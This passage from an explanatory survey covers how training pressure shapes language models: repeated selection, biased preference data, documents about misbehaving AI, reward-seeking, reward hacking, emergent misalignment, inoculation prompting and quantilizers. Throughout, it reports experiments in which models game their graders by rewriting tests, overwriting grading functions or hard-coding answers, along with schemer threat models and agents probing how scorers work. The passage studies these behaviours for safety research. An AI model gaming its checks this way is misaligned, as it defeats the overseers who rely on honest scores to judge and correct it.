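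There may also be no correct forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, so that a run has a 10% chance after a high forecast and an 80% chance after a low one. Every forecast is then wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a forecast that causes its own failure *self-defeating*. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such effects make accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. In 1954, others proved that a correct forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts this history and shows that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that influence events and still match how often those events occur. But matching those frequencies doesn't determine which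 of several possible outcomes a forecaster brings about.

It is uncertain whether a language model would exploit its influence over the text it predicts. Pretraining text already exists, so no prediction can change it, and training neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking its influence into account. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, argue that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs raises the risk. They discuss imitative amplification, in which people answer hard questions by putting simpler ones to the current model, and the next model learns to imitate their answers. If a person decides whether a plan is safe by asking the model whether it is safe, the next model learns to give whichever answer the current model gave. If every question instead really does reduce to simpler ones, only one final result is possible.

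One proposed safeguard is for people to commit to discarding some randomly chosen forecasts unread, and to ask the model what would happen in those cases. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this, partly because other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer would describe a world where nobody reads the forecast, although the person who asked will read it. He proposes that the predictor report a range chosen by a fixed rule, so it cannot choose between fixed points. Under his assumptions, if the chance of a bank run without any forecast were 30%, the rule would give a range from 10% to 30%. But to apply the rule, the predictor has to estimate how people would react to every range it might report. None of these papers tests a language model for self-fulfilling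 forecasts.

### Repeated selection

In the four-answer example, one round of exponential tilting with β = 1 raises the probability of D, the fabrication, from 2% to 17%. If the trained model becomes the base model for a second round, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(x)) again. After k rounds,

πₖ(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x))ᵏ = π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x))

This is the same as one round with every reward multiplied by k, or with β = 1/k.

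| Rounds | Chance of C (best answer) | Chance of D (fabrication) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 29% | 53% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 81% | 0.24 |

The first round improves the model, but the next two make it worse than it was at the start. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if the penalty in each round is relative to the latest model. If it is always relative to the original base model, the optimum stays the same and D remains at 17%.

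Repeating a fixed filter without noise changes nothing after the first round. But a filter that keeps the best of each new batch has a compounding effect, because its standard rises as the model's scores rise. Best-of-n raises F(x), the chance that an answer scores no higher than x, to the power n, and a second round raises the result to the power n again. Three exact rounds of *RAFT* with four answers per prompt therefore give the same distribution as best-of-64 from the original model. The chance of D rises from 8% after the first round to 73% after the third.

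*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing can happen when nobody sets out to optimise a reward. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures, and users request a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only those enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it is training on outputs that people have already selected.

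In their mathematical model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. As K grows, a round of retraining on the chosen outputs approaches a round of tilting with β = 1, so t rounds approach RLHF with β = 1/t. The change is slower when K is small. In our example, if users chose from four answers, the first round would raise D to about 6%, compared with 17% as K grows without bound. But if each new model trains only on chosen outputs, the process still converges on the outputs with the highest reward, and the variation in reward disappears.

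Mixing in real data at every round can stop this. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move when the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. If K is 4 and the chosen outputs make up 20%, their proof implies that no output can ever become more than four times as likely as it is in the real data. If the base model's probabilities matched the real data, D could never exceed 8%. Once the chosen outputs reach 25%, the proof guarantees no limit.

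They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that a simulated user had chosen. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to making aeroplanes within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever category it thought most likely. This reward didn't explicitly favour any category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of categories became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the mix stayed roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

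Two later papers examine less favourable conditions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds, again on CIFAR-10, that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a model when some of the people choosing outputs are trying to corrupt it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. Its experiments include news text written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The mathematics applies to text as well as images, but these experiments don't show how quickly the effect would build over generations of large language models. Developers who collect text from the web also can't easily know what share of it is real data, because people have already chosen which AI outputs to post there.

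### Answers that bias their own ratings

In RLHF, annotators often compare answers written by the model that developers are about to train. Their choices show which answer they preferred but not why. If the model's better answers also share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to show how this could happen.

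They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained the words "can you". The good answers mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the poor ones didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

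In 41.21% of the pairs, only the answer GPT-4.1 preferred mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the other answer did. Human raters' preferences showed a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. When two answers had similar content, however, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

Given two answers with similar content, the reward model trained on these pairs scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, with an average advantage of 0.61 points. Under the tilting formula, an advantage of that size multiplies the odds of mentioning "AI" by about 1.8 when β = 1, but by about 450 when β = 0.1. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-n also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a desire for self-preservation.

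Biased ratings don't explain all of this increase. Best-of-n also made "AI" more common when the researchers used four public reward models that preferred answers without the word. Those reward models chose the better answers, which happened to mention it more often. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the researchers used the biased preference data to train two other models whose better answers weren't more likely to mention "AI". By the point in training where each model's answers were best, the share that mentioned "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Biased ratings can therefore carry a habit from one model to another, but the effect here was much smaller than in the main experiment.

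A weak link between quality and the unwanted feature is enough for selection to amplify the feature. When answers that mentioned "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 still tripled their share, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, their share didn't rise. In another test, the researchers mixed the biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. Biased pairs needed to make up only 5% of the mix to produce about as much amplification as the full biased dataset.

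Collecting new ratings eventually helped, but for an unexpected reason: after the first rounds of training, nearly every answer mentioned "AI", so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. When the researchers trained the initial model again with the updated reward model, by the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but so did the quality of the answers. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking had a similar trade-off. They limited the share of answers mentioning "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the resulting models beat the initial one only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the share reached 100%, and the resulting model won more than 90% of comparisons.

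This kind of "tampering" does not require the model to manipulate its raters deliberately, or even to know that it is in training. The researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, so their experiments show what preference data can do when the link exists. They say it remains an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. A developer could check for one by testing whether a model's good and bad answers form two distinct groups, but the researchers' version of this check had a false positive rate of 56%.

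### Documents about how AI systems behave

When a chatbot flatters its users or cheats on a test, journalists and researchers write about it, and their articles can become training text for later models. If those models learn that AI systems behave this way, they may do the same.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this process in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about fictional versions of Claude, one in which Claude always hacks its rewards when it can and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it, so a model couldn't learn the behaviour by copying. They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a highly persuasive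 review of a phone.

In the largest model of the main series, documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a separate model, the first kind of document raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The results were less consistent in smaller models. Some criteria for reward hacking were vague, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, so an innocent answer could count as a hack.

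In a clearer experiment, the researchers first gave Haiku a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. They then gave it programming problems along with the code that would grade its answers, which had a flaw that let the model replace the test. Haiku tried to replace the test in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude, and in 0.02% if it had been trained on neither set. Only the version trained on the reward-hacking documents ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

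More realistic further training removed most of the serious effects. Attempts to replace the test fell to roughly zero, whether the training used supervised examples or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The increase in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one version of reinforcement learning. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind of further training, though some were too small to distinguish from chance. The effects tended to last better through reinforcement learning, probably because the model learned from its own outputs instead of examples written elsewhere. Hu and colleagues caution that they used an unusually large volume of documents and placed them all at the end of pretraining, which made the claims far more prominent than they would be in normal training text.

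Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, such as training its successor to follow its developers' goals or its own. There were two sets of these questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations from only one of them.

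| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The strongest evidence is for the effect of the good examples, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly reflect less consistent answers. There was no rise on the other questions. The filtered model's results are some evidence that ordinary text about AI has a harmful influence, but the filter also removed harmless discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the whole difference to stories of misbehaviour.

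The benefit of the good examples lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after these stages. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on such documents may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, training a model on text about misbehaving AI won't necessarily make it misbehave more.

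The timing of the documents mattered too. After the further training, the model that had read the good examples throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time. A model that had read them only in the final 1% of pretraining, and had seen about a tenth as many, made bad choices 15.2% of the time. Developers could therefore train an existing model on such documents without starting again. But Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and their further training didn't include the reinforcement learning that is now common for leading models. They also measured which action a model would pick from a list, so the results don't show what it would do during a long task.

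## Does training on high-scoring outputs teach a model to seek reward?

A coding model that overwrites its own tests may do so out of habit, because training made the trick more probable when answers containing it scored well. Or it may be aiming for a high score, and write whatever it works out the scorer will accept. Both kinds of model can behave identically as long as the scorer stays the same. If developers move the real tests out of reach, a model with the habit keeps overwriting a file that no longer matters, while a model that aims for a high score looks for another way to get one.

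Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as a model that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only choices, so a model can meet it without representing reward internally. Most experiments on reward hacking don't offer this choice. They measure how often a model cheats, and we have to infer from that whether it is a reward optimizer.

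### Reward as a target and reward as selection

Turner strongly disagrees with people who expect very capable trained models to be reward optimizers. In his view, reward shapes the model and need not be something the model wants. Each reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish away, the robot becomes more inclined to put rubbish away. Training can reinforce pressing the button only if the robot presses it at some point.

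Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan. But a network trained this way can learn to plan, and it might plan to get reward. So we can't tell from the type of algorithm alone whether training teaches a model to seek reward.

In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he replies to people who cite the spread of reward hacking as evidence against his claim. Models that hack usually find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into the code. His claim was about systems that mainly try to optimise the reward function for its own sake, for example by searching for the input that makes a reward model give its highest score. The distinction is fair, but it means the usual hacking experiments can't test his claim.

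Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, starts from a similar view of training but leaves more outcomes open. It argues that a model is more likely to end up with a motive if that motive leads to behaviour that gets the motive selected. A desire for reward could be selected this way, as could a collection of habits that each apply in some contexts, or almost any long-term goal if the model earns reward now in order to pursue that goal later.

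The formula for repeated success conditioning shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose that a model just tries to solve the problem in 99% of its attempts, and in the other 1% tries to pass the tests in any way it can. Both approaches solve half the problems honestly, but the second passes another 5% by exploiting faults in the tests. Each exact round of training on successes then multiplies the odds of the test-passing approach by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, so it becomes the more common approach after 49 rounds. If the tests had no faults, both approaches would succeed equally often and the odds would not change.

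However, a model with a fixed habit of exploiting those same faults would also pass 55% of the time, so selection can't separate it from the model that seeks a high score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motive. In a reply under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, its author says a model that seeks selection will more likely than not behave in use much as it did in training. He is more worried about a schemer, which behaves well in training to gain power for some other goal. He acknowledges in the later clarification that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system might revise its motives by reflecting on them.

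### Hacking learned from filtered data

A filter that uses the proxy reward can't remove every hack from the training data, because a successful hack is by definition an output that passes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when hacks get through. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the problem and another holds the test, and the model can edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The solution's true quality is easy to check against the original problem.

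The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, most of which could not be detected from the pass rate alone. The researchers trained several models on this data, then used reinforcement learning with the flawed test as the reward. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began with a hacking rate near zero and ended above 96%. Neither had learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone, and only two of the eight models trained that way did.

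Llama 3.1 8B went through both stages and still almost never hacked. How the other models cheated depended on their training. Qwen2.5-7B, whose training included o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that learned through reinforcement alone always changed the target. This looks more like a learned routine than a search for any available reward, although hacking also carried over to other programming benchmarks, where the old routine would not have been enough.

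*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) went further and removed all the hacks from the training data. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, with a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected ones without hacks, filtered out any hacks that remained, and checked the data by hand. This left 146 examples, each containing the model's reasoning followed by a program with no hack.

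They then trained the model on these examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking. The model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt in the training data, the hacking rate fell.

The reasoning in the honest examples is the likely cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for a wrong test but wrote the correct function anyway. With the prompt removed, nothing in the request explained why the model was thinking about the tests, so it learned to think about them unprompted.

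A calculation with invented numbers shows how such training could raise hacking. Suppose a model normally thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers, and hacks in 40% of those and 2% of the rest, or 5.8% overall. Under the leading prompt, it thinks about the tests in half its answers. After the hacks are filtered out, about 38% of the remaining answers still include that thinking. If training teaches the model to think about the tests that often, but halves its tendency to hack both with and without such thinking, the overall hacking rate rises to about 8%. Exact imitation would bring hacking to zero, since no example ends in a hack, but 146 examples are too few to teach that reliably.

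The same calculation suggests these examples could reduce hacking in a model that already thinks about tests most of the time. The researchers found something similar when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests the effect comes at least partly from the meaning of the text, not only from hidden patterns that can pass between models of the same kind.

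Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports his view that reward reinforces the computations behind an answer. A commenter objects that training favours whatever change most easily makes the text more probable, and that this change may not reinforce the computation that originally produced the text. No one trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning matters. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

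Similarly, a model can learn to hack its reward during reinforcement learning even when hacks are excluded from training. *Steering RL training* describes a test in which a model could earn reward by writing its own version of the function that graded it. The researchers knew exactly which outputs were hacks and excluded them from every update, but the hacking rate still reached 0.9%. The filter had left in correct answers that also overwrote the grading function, and these became more common. Penalising hacks instead of excluding them kept the rate at about zero.

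### How easily does hacking appear?

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trouble getting models to hack. For *Investigating reward hacking*, its researchers built about 750 programming problems whose graders had 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. A second, secure grader checked whether each solution really worked. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways, but hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the models were prompted to hack. In one example run, the gap between the two graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

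*Steering RL training* found the opposite with a smaller model from the same family. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the grading function in only 0.09% of answers. The prompt named the function but didn't mention that the model could replace it. Within about 80 to 100 steps, the model had learned to overwrite it in every run. After 200 steps, it overwrote the function without giving a correct answer 79% of the time, and alongside a correct answer another 14% of the time. It did this even when the researchers renamed the function.

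The design of the tasks may explain the difference. Every problem in *Steering RL training* had the same flaw, so a trick that worked on one would work on all of them. EleutherAI spread 26 flaws over its problems and suspects that learning to hack one problem doesn't readily lead Qwen 3 to hack others. A rare trick can also spread quickly once a model finds it. If 0.09% of answers attempt a hack, an attempt appears in a batch of 256 about once every four or five steps. If that hack is the only one of GRPO's 16 answers to a problem that passes, its reward is nearly four standard deviations above the group's average.

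EleutherAI instead fine-tuned models on 371 hacks of 13 kinds and tested them on 13 other kinds of flaw. The results depended on the model family. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. GPT-OSS had therefore learned something broader than the specific hacks it was trained on. This is closer to aiming at the score, although it could also be a general habit of looking for weaknesses in graders.

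The 14% of answers in *Steering RL training* that were correct but still overwrote the function are similarly ambiguous. They would have earned the reward anyway, which suggests that the model overwrote the function out of habit. But a reward-seeking model that wasn't sure its program was correct would also overwrite the function.

Cheating now makes it hard to measure what leading models can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents had shown an interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked. An aim to score well would explain this interest better than a fixed trick would, but an agent might also investigate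 a scorer to find out what the task requires.

### Does hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans. If reward hacking has the same effect, learning to exploit a flaw in a programming test could change how a model answers questions about people or power.

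*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), provides a dataset for testing this. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and confirmed that the model became misaligned more broadly. A closely matched dataset without the hacks did not have this effect, so the hacks must have contributed. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malicious intent from the examples and shifts its general character to match, much as in the persona selection model.

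The effect varies between models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Africa and Holmes trained three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on the same kind of data, then asked them eight open questions under prompts that described the unwanted behaviour. Training raised the share of misaligned answers from 12.0% to 30.4% in Qwen. The share barely rose in Gemma, from 11.8% to 12.7%, and stayed at zero in OLMo. All three models had learned to game the metrics in their training tasks, so this gaming can increase without much other misbehaviour.

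These datasets contain finished examples of hacking. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) also found emergent misalignment when it studied hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its own models. Misaligned behaviour remained in some contexts after MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model further with RLHF, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues note in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). According to *Steering RL training*, penalising hacks with perfect knowledge of which answers were hacks also reduced the spread to other misbehaviour.

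Dubiński and colleagues show that ordinary tests can easily miss remaining misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, 25% were misaligned. A model that had learned to hack tests might similarly seem harmless in conversation but misbehave when a request looks like a programming task.

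### Asking for the behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts but keeps the answers the same. Suppose a dataset contains programs that work only for the given test. The developer adds a line to each training prompt asking for code that passes this test and fails on other inputs, then trains the model on the same programs. Because the prompts ask for these programs, the model can learn to write them on request instead of by default. The developer leaves the line out when the model is used.

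Tan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of surprise. If a hack has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt, the loss for imitating it is 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards it. If the added request raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only 0.2, and the model needs to change much less. To test this, they taught one model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Alice" then inoculated the model against capitals, which it had not done before.

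Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found more support for this explanation. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But in a fifth test, with a Qwen 2 model that had not learned to follow instructions, the prompts protected the model even though none of them produced any hacking, so surprise can't be the whole explanation there. Africa and Holmes cite work that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, though, unrelated requests such as avoiding the C# language worked much worse.

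After training with two of the four inoculation prompts, that Qwen 2 model wrote more correct programs than it had before, even though every training example was a hack. The model could still learn the format of a good answer and the syntax of the language from these examples. The results depended on the prompt's wording. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Protection in the programming test also seemed to weaken with longer training.

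The choice of prompt determines what the model avoids learning. Tan and colleagues' general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on reward hacks. But the models still hacked, because the prompt described malice and not hacking. A developer who wants to prevent both the misalignment and the hacking needs a prompt that covers both, and so has to know about the hacking in advance.

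The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. *Steering RL training* instead measured whether the model would still hack after the prompt was removed. Some runs hacked rarely and others almost always, and the prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. These results are compatible, since a model may learn to overwrite tests without becoming malicious.

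#### Changing the prompt between writing and training

In *recontextualization*, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. These answers are better behaved than those the model would usually write under the permissive prompt, so training should teach it to behave well even when it has permission not to.

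The experiment with GPT-4o-mini's honest answers switched prompts in the opposite direction, generating answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking and training on them under an ordinary one, and this made hacking worse. A switch in either direction means the model trains on answers generated under a different prompt, so the exact link between imitating successes and REINFORCE no longer holds.

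#### What remains after inoculation

The main drawback of inoculation is that the original prompt, or something like it, can bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes measured this by training models on hard-coded answers to programming problems. Their English inoculation prompt appeared on half of the training examples, and the other half showed good behaviour. The table shows how often the models hard-coded answers to new problems.

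| Model | No inoculation, not asked to hard-code | Inoculated, not asked | Original model, asked | Inoculated, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

Inoculation almost eliminated unrequested hard-coding, but the inoculated Qwen and OLMo models complied with requests to hard-code about twice as often as the originals. This increase matters little if only the developer writes the prompts, but it matters more if users can write them too or if an ordinary request happens to resemble the inoculation prompt.

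A prompt can accidentally revive a behaviour that training had tied to a different prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler, while a model trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, and in some runs even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" made the claim substantially more common. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly also produce the internal activity most similar to that of the training prompt. This may be why an instruction with similar words but the opposite meaning can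 revive the behaviour.

The problem can be smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to 21.6% of unrelated questions if the inoculation prompt was present. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. In a similar test, Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers.

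Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type. They taught the model what the token meant, used it in place of the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before using the model. When asked to hard-code answers, Qwen complied 29.7% of the time and OLMo 10.4%, both below their original rates, but Gemma still complied 73.7% of the time. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

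Deleting the token also doesn't remove what the model learned. When Gemma was trained on reckless sports advice, an attacker with access to its weights could search for a prompt that brought back nearly as much of the reckless behavior as with ordinary inoculation. The same search failed on Qwen. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related method. Telling the model it was "in quarantine mode" increased misalignment, even without the special token used in training.

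## Is conditioning on a score safer than reinforcement learning?

Some alignment researchers have proposed avoiding the problems of reinforcement learning by training a model to predict text from its score, then asking it for text with a high score. Sam Marks makes a version of this case in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, starting with pictures of cats. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A model trained on captioned pictures and asked for one captioned "cat" produces a picture of an ordinary cat.

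Marks wants agents that resemble the second program. A model that imitates people who scored well should mostly do things that people do. If nobody in the training data knocks over a vase, the model probably won't either, even if the reward function doesn't penalize it. The model also learns from existing records, so it can't break anything during training.

Supporters add that conditioning preserves variety. A model asked for a 6 out of 7 should write every kind of answer that earned a 6, each about as often as usual, while RLHF with a weak KL penalty concentrates on whatever scores best. The user can also ask for a good score that people reach regularly, since many honest answers earn one, while a record score may be possible only by fooling the rater. Lambert, by contrast, calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every available increase in reward.

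The approach needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if they do it badly. RLHF needs only people who can judge the results, so it covers more tasks. Marks mentions managing a power grid as a task where demonstrations might not work.

### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks describes three versions of the request:

- **A fixed score.** The user picks a satisfactory score, such as 100 points in a game, and keeps asking for it as the model improves. The system settles for good enough.
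- **A percentile.** The user asks for the 95th percentile of the scores seen so far, and the target rises as the scores rise. Marks is most enthusiastic about this version.
- **Exponential weighting.** The program favours high scores in proportion to the exponential of the reward. Marks is more nervous about this one, because an action with a very high reward will come up often even if it was rare in the data.

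The third version produces the same distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty. The program draws a target score with probability proportional to how common the score is times the exponential of the score, then asks the model for an answer with that score. In the four-answer example, it requests each answer's score exactly as often as exponential tilting would produce that answer. A system can therefore condition on scores and still have every fault of the RLHF optimum.

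### The quantilizer bound

Marks prefers the percentile version because it resembles a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of using the base distribution. The limit is therefore ten times the base distribution's expected cost for the top tenth and a hundred times for the top hundredth.

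Restricting the choice to the top-scoring fraction q of outputs makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as before. So if no output has negative harm, the average harm can rise by at most the same factor. This bound holds even if we don't know which outputs are harmful or how they get undeserved high scores.

The table applies this to the four-answer example.

| Request | Chance of C (best answer) | Chance of D (fabrication) | Average true quality |
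|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8% | 2% | 0.49 |
| Top half | 16% | 4% | 0.59 |
| Top tenth | 80% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Top twentieth | 60% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Top fiftieth | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |
| A score of exactly 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| A score of exactly 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

Conditioning on the top tenth raises D from 2% to 20%, the most the bound allows. It still gives better answers on average than best-of-n at any n or exponential tilting at any β. But a quantilizer that keeps less than about the top 4% gives worse answers on average than the base model.

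Asking for a score of exactly 2 does best, but only because no bad answer happens to score 2. Conditioning on an exact score has a weaker guarantee, because it divides the probability of each matching output by the share of outputs with that score. If only one output in a million gets the requested score and that output is harmful, the model will write it every time. Marks's percentile version has the same weakness if the model conditions on the single score at the 95th percentile. Conditioning on the whole top 5% restores the stronger guarantee.

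Best-of-n has a similar guarantee because it makes any answer at most n times as likely. With ten samples, the chance of D is 18%, close to the quantilizer's 20%. Under the same limit, the quantilizer gets a higher average proxy reward, 2.20 compared with 1.83. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the base model gives dangerous advice once in a billion answers, the top tenth does so at most once in a hundred million. If the base model does so once in twenty answers, the bound allows dangerous advice in up to half of the top tenth. The guarantee also has to apply to a whole plan rather than to each step, because an agent that picks from the top tenth at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base model. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers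 behave poorly in repeated games.

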